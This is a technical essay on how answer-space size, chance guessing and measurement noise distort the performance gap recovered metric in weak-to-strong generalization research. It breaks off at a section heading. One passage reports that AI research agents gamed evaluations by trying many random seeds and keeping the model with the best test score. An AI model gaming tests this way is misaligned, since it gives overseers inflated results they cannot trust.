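# Answer-Space Size, Chance Agreement and the Performance Gap Recovered in Weak-to-Strong Experiments

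## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than its teacher. It interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day be the less capable teachers. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check to see whether it is safe and does what was requested.

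People cannot grade an experiment if no human can judge the model's output. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore studied a scaled-down version of the problem, in which a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a much larger one stands in for the superhuman model. The experimenters have the true answers to the task, so they can grade the results. The setup works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key.

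The large model is not guaranteed to do better than its teacher, because it is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. It could still do better because pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, may have already made it able to do the task. The weak labels would then only need to indicate which task to do.

The small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes are for today's large models. The large model's pretraining text also probably included questions like the test questions. Both differences would make present results look better than the real case. The simplification that matters here is that most of the test tasks allow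 only two answers, whereas a model writing a million lines of code has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs. Burns and colleagues list extending the experiments to complicated generative tasks as future work.

### The three training runs

Each experiment consists of three fine-tuning runs on a single task. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples.

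The *supervisor* is the small model. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the supervisor on one half with the true labels. Its accuracy on separate test questions is w. The supervisor then answered the questions in the other half, and those answers became the labels for the next run.

The *student* is the large model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. It never sees a true label. Its test accuracy is s.

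The *ceiling* is the same large model trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues treat its test accuracy, c, as an approximation to "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

On the language tasks, the student's training labels were the supervisor's probabilities (for example, 80% true and 20% false). On the chess puzzles, each label was the single move that the supervisor rated most likely. In both cases, the experimenters tested each model by comparing its answers with the true ones.

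Researchers still use this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three runs as the usual procedure, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses them to compare human and AI researchers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling, while a team of AI agents closed 97%. Each of the three tasks in that study had two possible answers.

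### The performance gap recovered

Those percentages are values of the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

The numerator of PGR is the student's improvement over the supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels, and the denominator is the improvement that true labels would have brought. Suppose that on 1,000 test questions the supervisor gets 700 right, the student 800 and the ceiling 900. Then w = 0.70, s = 0.80 and c = 0.90, so PGR = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. The student gets 100 more questions right than the supervisor, while the ceiling gets 200 more.

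A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A ratio is useful because it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. A gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy scores 0.25 if training on true labels would have gained 40, and about 0.91 if it would have gained 11.

PGR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the student is less accurate than its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one method that the AI agents devised recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but worsened performance on code. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used Gemma-2b to supervise the much larger Llama2-70b on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The supervisor solved 11.6% of the test problems and the student 10.0%, for a PGR of −25.81%.

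The PGR of −26% comes from a difference of eight problems on a 500-problem test, of which the supervisor solved 58 and the student 50. The score implies a gap between supervisor and ceiling of about 6.2 points, or 31 problems. An accuracy near 10% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is a fifth of that gap even before accounting for uncertainty in w and c. Yang and colleagues found that the differences in PGR between their supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and they used plain accuracy in their main results.

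PGR is more sensitive to measurement error when its denominator, c − w, is small. With w = 0.70 and c = 0.90, an error of one point in measuring s changes PGR by 0.05. With c = 0.72, the same error changes it by 0.5, so a student that recovered half the gap could appear to have recovered all or none of it. In a series of mathematics runs in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling 19.6%. Students with accuracies between 12.0% and 21.8% received PGRs from 7% to 127%. Values above 100% are valid because the ceiling comes from a training run on a limited number of true labels, and a student with a better training method can exceed it.

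PGR is meaningless when the supervisor is more accurate than the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes such a pair on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The supervisor reached 0.894 and the ceiling 0.891. A student at 0.888, worse than both, would have had a PGR of 2, because the numerator and denominator would both be negative. The paper treats PGR as invalid for this pair and leaves the entry blank.

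Experimenters have several ways to deal with a small gap, each with a drawback. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, excluded four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random true item above a random false one, rather than by accuracy. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across language tasks, which a few extreme values barely affect. Experimenters can also drop the ratio. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of models that predict human preferences, reports the student's distance from the ceiling in accuracy points. Its best method averaged 0.11 points above the ceiling on the kind of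 data it was trained for and 5.45 points below it on unfamiliar data. This measure is more stable than PGR but doesn't show how far the supervisor was from the ceiling.

### How many answers are possible

PGR is calculated from three accuracies alone, so a PGR of 0.5 could come from true/false questions or from arithmetic problems whose answer can be any number. A question's *answer space* is the set of answers a model may give, and K is the number of answers in that set. *Chance accuracy* is the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 1/K when each question has one right answer.

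| Type of question | K | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True/false judgment | 2 | 50% |
| Four-option question | 4 | 25% |
| Chess move | about 30 to 35 legal moves on average, or about 2,000 in all | about 3%, or 0.05% |
| Image label | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Free-form number | no fixed limit | close to 0 |

Most questions in this research have two possible answers. A typical item in the 22 language datasets of Burns and colleagues gives the model a science question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. Some of these datasets are multiple-choice tests converted to true/false items. Burns and colleagues' preference task also has K = 2, since the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person liked better. When the labels are unbalanced, a model can score above 50% without reading the statements. If 70% of the statements in a test are true, for example, a model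 that always answers "true" scores 70%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoids this by using test sets with equal numbers of each label, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

School-style tests have a few more options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives chance accuracies of 25% for OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each, and 20% for CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five.

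In chess, K can depend on how one counts the possible answers. Burns and colleagues had their models write out the next move in a puzzle and gave credit only for the best one. A player who knows the rules chooses among the legal moves, which number between 30 and 35 on average. A model that writes its move as text is not given a list of legal moves. The chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) spreads its probability over roughly two thousand possible moves and has to learn which of them the position allows. The choice of count hardly affects chance accuracy, which is near zero either way. It matters more for arguments about how many wrong moves a student might plausibly play. Even the legal moves are probably too many for that purpose, because a competent player would not seriously consider most of them.

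Image classification has a large but fixed K. ImageNet, which Burns and colleagues used for a side experiment, has 1,000 categories. Free-form arithmetic has no fixed K. One word problem in Yang and colleagues says that Bob has 10 roommates and that John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor missed the word "twice" and answered 15 instead of 25. Yang and colleagues remark that such reasoning tasks offer "minimal benefit from guessing".

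The size of the answer space also affects how to interpret *raw agreement*, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the two agree on every question, s equals w and PGR is 0. But a PGR of 0 does not imply full agreement, because a student can also score 0 by correcting fifty of the supervisor's answers and getting wrong fifty others that the supervisor got right. Burns and colleagues found that raw agreement was consistently high under plain fine-tuning and often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. When it does, the student must share some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. Raw agreement is not corrected for chance, and two models that err independently will agree by chance far more often when there are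 two possible answers than when there are a thousand.

### Two suspicions about two-answer tasks

Burns and colleagues want a student that can disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. On a two-answer task, any student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is correct. Suppose the roommate problem is turned into a true/false item, "John has 15 roommates", and the supervisor labels it true. A student that answers "false" is right whether it worked out 25, reached a different wrong number, or merely found 15 implausible. If the item asks for the number instead, only a student that answers 25 is marked correct. A high PGR on true/false items might therefore reflect an ability to notice errors, with little ability to correct them.

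The other suspicion is that the 50% floor inflates PGR. If a supervisor answers some questions reliably and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 70% on a balanced true/false test means that it answers 40% reliably and gets the other 30 points from lucky guesses on the remaining 60%. On four-option questions, the same score would mean that it answers 60% reliably. Guessing raises the student's and the ceiling's accuracies in the same way, so all three accuracies fall in the upper half of the scale, where the student might look closer to its ceiling than it is. Whether this inflates PGR depends on how much of the gain from guessing cancels when the formula subtracts w from both s and c.

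## What a student gains by disagreeing with a wrong supervisor

Any gain that a student makes over its supervisor comes from the questions on which they differ, and its size depends on three rates:

- The *detection rate*, h, is the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives a different answer.
- The *repair rate*, r, is the share of those different answers that are right.
- The *spoiling rate*, d, is the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student replaces with a wrong one.

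"Detection" here refers only to the student's behavior. A student that departs from a wrong label by accident raises h as much as one that identified the error.

### Where the student's right answers come from

Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right. The student disagrees with 5% of those right answers, which is 35 questions, and with 40% of the supervisor's 300 errors, which is 120 questions. If the student picks each replacement at random from the remaining answers, it corrects all 120 of those errors when there are two possible answers and about 40 when there are four.

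| Supervisor | Student | Share of all questions | Questions, K = 2 | Questions, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | w(1 − d) | 665 | 665 |
| Right | Wrong answer | wd | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | (1 − w)(1 − h) | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong | Right answer | (1 − w)hr | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | (1 − w)h(1 − r) | 0 | 80 |

The student is right when it keeps a right answer or repairs a wrong one, so its accuracy is

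s = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)hr

Subtracting w gives the student's gain, and dividing by the gap between supervisor and ceiling gives the PGR:

PGR = [(1 − w)hr − wd] / (c − w)

This follows from counting answers, so it holds for any student on any test whose questions each have one right answer, however the student came to its answers.

With two possible answers, r is always 1, so every disagreement either adds a correct answer or removes one. With three or more, the student and supervisor can give different wrong answers, which leaves the score unchanged even though the student departed from a wrong label.

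### A student that notices errors and guesses

The student in the example has some ability to notice errors and no ability to correct them. Its repair rate is 1/(K − 1), since it guesses among the K − 1 answers that the supervisor did not give. With a ceiling of c = 0.90 and the other rates as before, its score depends heavily on K:

| K | Repair rate | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
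| 2 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.725 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.705 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.695 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.678 | −0.108 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.665 | −0.175 |

These figures are calculations from assumed rates, not experimental results. The same behaviour recovers over two fifths of the gap on true/false items but almost nothing on four-option questions. With five or more options, it makes the student worse than its supervisor, because the student's lucky corrections no longer make up for the 35 right answers it changes to wrong ones.

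Another student has the same h and d but usually knows the right answer when it disagrees with a wrong supervisor, so r = 0.8 on any task with more than two answers. Its PGR is 0.305 for every K above 2. On two-answer items its PGR is 0.425, the same as the guesser's. With binary scoring, a student can therefore reach a high PGR just by detecting the supervisor's errors, and the score can't be used to tell whether the student knew the answer to the underlying question.

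The guesser's repair rate of 1/(K − 1) is a reference point, not a lower limit. A student will repair a larger share of the errors it notices if it can rule out some of the remaining options, but it may repair a smaller share if it holds a common misconception.

The calculation also holds h and d fixed while K changes, but in real models they may change with K. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and had them revise their own answers for up to five rounds. On questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the models seldom changed a multiple-choice answer, right or wrong. Both helpful and harmful changes were more common in the open-ended form. The experiment had no supervisor, but it suggests that the answer format affects how often a model departs from an existing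 answer, as well as how often a departure succeeds.

### Disagreement is cheap on two-answer tasks, but not free

Researchers have good reason to want students that copy their supervisors less. Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. Agreement between student and supervisor fell, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) treats reduced imitation as a general principle for getting more out of weak labels, but allows that the kind of disagreement might also matter.

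On a two-answer task, a student can lose as well as gain by disagreeing with its supervisor, because it isn't told when the supervisor is wrong.

Take a student that has no idea. It copies the supervisor except on a random fraction e of questions, where it switches to a random other answer. Then h and d both equal e. The student loses we from the right answers it abandons and gains (1 − w)e/(K − 1) from lucky repairs, for a net loss of

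e(Kw − 1) / (K − 1)

Random disagreement lowers accuracy on every task where the supervisor's accuracy, w, is greater than the 1/K expected from guessing among K answers. This includes two-answer tasks.

The size of the loss depends on K. With w = 0.60 and e = 0.10, the student changes 100 answers in 1,000, of which 60 were right and 40 wrong. On a two-answer task, all 40 wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls by 0.02. With four possible answers, only about 13 become right, and accuracy falls by 0.047. As K grows, the loss approaches 0.06. If the ceiling is 0.80, PGR is −0.10 for K = 2 and −0.23 for K = 4, and it approaches −0.30 as K grows.

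So the same indiscriminate disagreement lowers accuracy by up to three times as much when there are many possible answers. The contrast is sharper for weaker supervisors. At w = 0.55, the loss is 0.01 with two answers and approaches 0.055 with many. With a supervisor this weak, a training method that makes the student contradict its labels more often, but no more selectively, would do little visible harm on a two-answer test.

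### How often the supervisor must be wrong

How selective does a student have to be? Let q be the share of disagreements on which the supervisor was wrong. An average disagreement then gains qr questions and loses 1 − q, so the student comes out ahead when

q > 1 / (1 + r)

On a two-answer task, the student gains if the supervisor was wrong on more than half of the questions where they disagree. With K possible answers, a student that guesses at random among the answers the supervisor didn't choose gains if the supervisor was wrong on more than 1 − 1/K of those questions. This threshold is 75% with four answers and 90% with ten. In the worked example, the supervisor was wrong on 120 of the 155 disagreements, or 77%. That is above the threshold for four answers but below the 80% threshold for five, so the PGR in the table changes sign between four and five answers.

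The threshold gets harder to reach as the supervisor gets better, because there are fewer errors to find. At w = 0.70, the supervisor's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 7 to 3. To break even on a two-answer task, a student must be at least 2.3 times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one. At w = 0.95, the factor is 19.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for a language model that answers a question twice, and gives an example. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems alone, then attempted all 500 again while shown a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 errors (40%) and changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones (27%). Although it corrected errors at a higher rate than it spoiled right answers, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because it had started with about five times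 as many right answers as errors.

A two-answer experiment has results on both sides of the one-half threshold. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, using as its supervisor a crude rule that checked whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often. On negative reviews that contained these words, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, while the student disagreed with it on 12% and was wrong on 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, while the student disagreed with it on 29% and was wrong on 35%.

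Because there are only two answers, these figures determine how often the rule was wrong when the student disagreed with it. The rule was wrong in about 79% of disagreements on negative reviews and about 47% on positive reviews, just short of break-even. The student disagreed far more on positive reviews, where it gained nothing by doing so. These percentages are approximate because the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

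Lang and colleagues explain such corrections by how the close paraphrases of a mislabelled review are labelled. If most of them have the right label, a student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong. Their measure of this overlap was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones.

The same reasoning applies to a result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In a handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it agreed with the truth. Both totals include the right answers that the student kept, so the student must have corrected more of the supervisor's errors than it copied. On a two-answer task, this means it departed from more than half of them. That is a high detection rate, but it doesn't show how many of those errors the student could have corrected if rejecting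 the supervisor's answer had not left only the right one.

### A parallel in self-correction

Research on *self-correction*, in which a language model reviews and revises its own answer, ran into the same problem in 2023. The model's first answer corresponds to the supervisor's label, and its revised answer corresponds to the student's answer. Several studies had reported large improvements, but the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model retried every wrong answer and never revised a right one. This amounted to perfect detection with no spoiling, and the model only had to find a replacement.

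Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked how much of the improvement from revision would remain if random guesses replaced the model's revised answers. They used the five-option questions of CommonSenseQA, with an answer key to identify which answers needed revising. In up to two rounds, GPT-3.5's own revisions raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%, while guessing among the remaining options raised it to 87.9%. GPT-4 started at 82.0% and reached 85.5% with its own revisions and 91.0% with guessing. Guessing would reach 100% after four rounds because each question has only four wrong options.

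The first guess is right a quarter of the time and the second, with one more option eliminated, a third of the time. These odds reproduce the published figures, in which GPT-3.5 rises from 75.8% to 81.9% and then 87.9%, and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 86.5% and then 91.0%. (The formula printed in the paper divides by 5 − k, where k is the number of the round. It gives these results only if k is the upcoming round, but the text defines k as the round just finished.) On questions with two options, a single guess would have taken both models to 100%.

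Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA, where guessing would correct 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, which means it corrected 35% of its errors. The GSM8K result is much better evidence that the model could find the correct answer, even though the share is smaller, because a random number would almost never be right.

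The final version of the paper omits the guessing baseline and focuses on results without the answer key. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, so the model must have changed at least about half of its answers that were right to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by less than one point.

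Later studies separated noticing an error from fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked five models to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 53% of the time. When told where the mistake was, models corrected many of their wrong answers and changed few right answers to wrong ones. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly concluded that the bottleneck was the model's feedback on its own work, and that self-correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available.

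Correcting an error is sometimes harder than detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) showed GPT-3.5 its own wrong solutions to 168 harder GSM8K problems and asked whether each was correct. The model rejected 137 of them (82%). When asked to check and correct the same solutions, it reached the right number on 45 (27%). The detection question has only two possible answers, so the figures show how differently one model can score on the same errors when it has to reject an answer and when it has to supply one. The 82% may overstate the model's ability to detect errors, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model inclined to answer "incorrect" would also have done well.

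*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the accounting identity from this section, with hr as a single rate, and found that pushing a model to be more critical also made it spoil more right answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a prompt that urged Llama3-8B to look for errors raised the share of wrong answers it corrected by 32.5 percentage points and the share of right answers it spoiled by 31.4 points. On GSM8K, the increases were 3.0 and 14.0 points. Calculated from these rates, accuracy fell by about 7 points on BoolQ and 9 on GSM8K, compared with asking the question again. The model overturned far fewer right answers on GSM8K but lost more accuracy, which fits the calculation for random disagreement, although the two tasks differ in more than the number of answers.

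Newer models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without an answer key and, taken together, they improved on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT, which asks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. The number of possible answers doubles with each variable, so a guess is unlikely to fix a mistake, but checking a proposed answer is easy. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of all its SAT answers and made none wrong that had been right. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it corrected 12.75% of its answers but made 13.25% wrong, so it ended slightly worse than it began.

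## What the chance floor does to the recovered gap

The 50% chance floor on two-answer tasks does not by itself raise PGR. If the supervisor, student and ceiling models all have the same odds of being right when they guess, the effect of guessing cancels out of the ratio. It no longer cancels when those odds differ between models. The floor also makes PGR harder to measure.

### Why a shared floor cancels

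School examiners met the problem of lucky guesses long before AI researchers did. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains their remedy, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. The score is R − W/(K − 1), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Someone who guesses at all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. If the test-taker leaves nothing blank, dividing this score by the number of questions gives

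corrected accuracy = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where a is the raw accuracy. Pure guessing now scores 0 and a perfect paper still scores 1.

Applying the correction to all three models subtracts the same 1/K from each accuracy, which leaves the differences between them alone, and then divides by the same number:

corrected s − corrected w = (s − w) / (1 − 1/K)

corrected c − corrected w = (c − w) / (1 − 1/K)

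PGR divides the first difference by the second, so the factor 1 − 1/K cancels and PGR stays the same. This holds for any three accuracies, whether or not the models guess.

PGR is also unaffected by any other change that shifts and scales all three scores alike. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable, instead of accuracy. If the loss is the error rate, the two definitions give identical values. The area under the ROC curve, which EleutherAI used, is not a linear function of accuracy, so PGRs based on it can differ from accuracy-based PGRs.

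A simple model of guessing shows the cancellation. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses among all K options with equal probability. If it knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/K.

| | Share known | Accuracy, K = 2 | Accuracy, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Student | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ceiling | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
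| PGR | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The student knows the answers its supervisor knows, plus the answers to another 20% of the questions. With two answer choices, this adds only 10 points of accuracy, because the supervisor would guess half of those extra questions right anyway. With ten choices, it adds 18 points. The ceiling's lead over the supervisor grows in the same proportion, from 20 points with two choices to 36 with ten.

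Two-answer tasks may still reward a student for noticing errors it can't correct. Such a student has partial knowledge, which the know-or-guess model leaves out. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem either, because the student that noticed errors and guessed has the same PGR before and after the correction, 0.425 with two answers and 0.025 with four.

The cancellation also requires the same correction for every question in the test. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, has questions with different numbers of options and applies the examiners' penalty to each question separately, which gives questions with few options more weight. Suppose half of a test's questions have two answers and half have ten, and the supervisor knows 40% of each half while the ceiling knows 80%. A student that knows 80% of the two-answer half and 40% of the ten-answer half has a raw PGR of 0.36,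 but a PGR of 0.5 after question-by-question correction. Subtracting chance without rescaling doesn't change the PGR, because it lowers the supervisor, student and ceiling averages by the same amount. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the Gopher model, subtracted chance this way for 62 tasks with between two and 34 options, and the broad pattern of its results did not change.

Unlike PGR, differences in accuracy points depend on the chance floor. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the best method scored 5.45 points below the ceiling on unfamiliar data. Weak supervision accounted for 0.23 of those points, and the change of data accounted for the rest. If each question is a choice between two replies, correcting for guessing doubles the 5.45 points to 10.90 and the 0.23 to 0.46.

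### The floor makes PGR less precise

Guessing narrows the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and a narrower gap magnifies measurement error in PGR. The standard error of an accuracy s measured on n independent questions is √(s(1 − s)/n) (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 500 questions, the student in the table has a standard error of 1.8 points when there are two answers and 2.1 points when there are ten. Dividing these by the gaps of 20 and 36 points gives PGR a standard error of about 0.09 with two answers and 0.06 with ten, counting only the sampling error in s. A two-answer test would need 1,125 questions to match the precision of the 500-question ten-answer test.

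The accuracies of the supervisor and ceiling are uncertain too. But all three models answer the same questions, and Miller shows that comparing models question by question removes the noise they share, such as an unusually easy set of questions. This reduces the error more with ten answers than with two, because lucky guesses are noise the models don't share, and a two-answer test has more of them. If each stronger model can answer without guessing every question that the weaker ones can, and all of them guess independently on the rest, the full standard error of PGR is about 0.09 with two answers and 0.05 with ten. On these assumptions, a two-answer test needs about four times as many questions to reach the same precision.

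Test theory has a general version of this result. Zimmerman and Williams (2003) note in *A New Look at the Influence of Guessing...* that lucky guesses add error variance and make both multiple-choice and true/false tests less reliable.

Experimenters can remove much of the luck by scoring a model on the probability it gives to the right answer, which Miller recommends when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. A model split evenly between two answers then gets 0.5 every time, rather than 1 or 0 at random. In the know-or-guess example, this reduces the PGR error caused by the student's score to about 0.055 for every K, which removes the two-answer test's disadvantage. Real models seldom split their probability so evenly when they are unsure, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

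Published error bars often omit sources of error. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for one student. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is about 0.21, and 0.009 divided by 0.21 is roughly 0.042, so the PGR margin seems to treat the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies as exact. Error bars can also be too small when they ignore that some questions are related. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Converting a multiple-choice question into several true/false items also produces related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

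A longer test does not reduce variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes this point about runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training data. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some AI agents exploited this variation by trying many seeds, keeping the model with the best test score and using it to train the next one.

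PGR can be imprecise even when the chance floor is low, because the gap may be small for other reasons. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* scored the same 13 students on 500 competition problems and on the full set of 5,000. Guessing earns almost nothing on either set, but the gap on the 500 problems was only 8.2 points, so a difference of three correct answers moved PGR by 7 percentage points. Eight students matched or beat the ceiling on the small set, but only three did on the full set, and one student's PGR fell from 100% to 76%. The paper concludes that the 500 problems are a reliable stand-in for the full set. That seems fair for roughly ranking the students, but less so for judging whether a student has caught up with its ceiling.

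### Averages and medians over small gaps

Sampling noise can hide a small difference in ability on a two-answer test. Suppose the supervisor can answer 70% of the questions without guessing, the ceiling can answer 75%, and both guess at random on the rest. On 500 ten-answer questions, the gap in accuracy is 4.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3 if the models are compared question by question. With two answers per question, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points and the standard error rises to 1.7, so the supervisor would match or beat the ceiling in roughly one such test in twelve.

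A ratio is hard to estimate reliably when its denominator might be zero. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that if the denominator has normally distributed error, the ratio has no mean or variance. In practice, one can ignore this when the denominator is many standard errors from zero. Otherwise, a correct confidence interval may be unbounded, and averaging the ratios over more tasks may not help. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centre on zero, the average of many ratios is no more informative than a single one.

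One task with an outlying PGR can distort the mean. If four tasks give PGRs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and a fifth with a tiny measured gap gives 3.0, the mean is 1.0 but the median is 0.5. This is a good reason to report medians, as Burns and colleagues did.

But medians are biased too, and over many tasks with very small gaps the median PGR will drift towards 0.5 even if the students recovered nothing. If the supervisor, student and ceiling are equally good on every task, there is no gap to recover and the order of their scores is random. Each is equally likely to have the middle score. PGR is between 0 and 1 when the student is in the middle, above 1 when the ceiling is, and negative when the supervisor is. Swapping the supervisor's and ceiling's scores turns a PGR of x into 1 − x, so the values are symmetric around 0.5 and their median is 0.5.

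Noise does not explain the best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR over 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If there had been no real difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the student's ceiling, noise would have kept both medians near 50%. A median of 50% from models of similar ability would be more suspect.

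Excluding tasks with small or negative gaps helps only if the exclusion rule is sound. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* left PGR blank where the supervisor beat the ceiling, but still computed it for a pair on GSM8K with accuracies of 11.6% and 12.6%, a difference of about 13 of the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. Excluding tasks by their measured gap also biases the selection toward tasks where luck widened the gap. It is safer to pick models with a large expected gap beforehand, as Wen and colleagues did, or to divide the total gain over all tasks by the total gap. With totals, the correction for guessing does matter if K varies between tasks, because the same difference in knowledge produces fewer raw points on a two-answer task than on one with more answers.

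### When the models guess with different odds

A more capable model that does not know an answer may still be able to rule out most of the wrong ones. Suppose the student and ceiling can narrow ten options to two before they guess, while the supervisor guesses among all ten. In the two-answer version, each question offers only the two options the student and ceiling could not choose between.

| | Share known | Options left when guessing, K = 10 | Accuracy, K = 10 | Accuracy, K = 2 |
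|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.4 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Student | 0.4 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling | 0.8 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PGR | | | 0.55 | 0 |

The student knows no more answers than its supervisor, yet it recovers over half the gap on the ten-answer test, so having more possible answers can raise PGR as well as lower it. The ability to eliminate wrong options is real knowledge, and a test with ten answers rewards it. But someone who took the 0.55 as evidence that the student had learned to find right answers would be mistaken. (The two-answer result also depends on the wrong option being a hard one. A student would easily reject one of the eight options it can rule out.)

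The usual correction can't fix this because it subtracts the same 1/K from all three models' accuracies. The student and ceiling would need a correction for guessing between two options, and the supervisor for guessing among ten, but the number of options each model was choosing from can't be determined from accuracy alone.

The same problem arises in testing people. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that test-takers either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary gives the example of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. That person can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of 0. Misinformation has the opposite effect, because someone who rules out the right answer and guesses among the others will always be wrong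 and score below chance. For both reasons, corrected accuracy does not estimate the share of answers a model knows.

### Unbalanced labels

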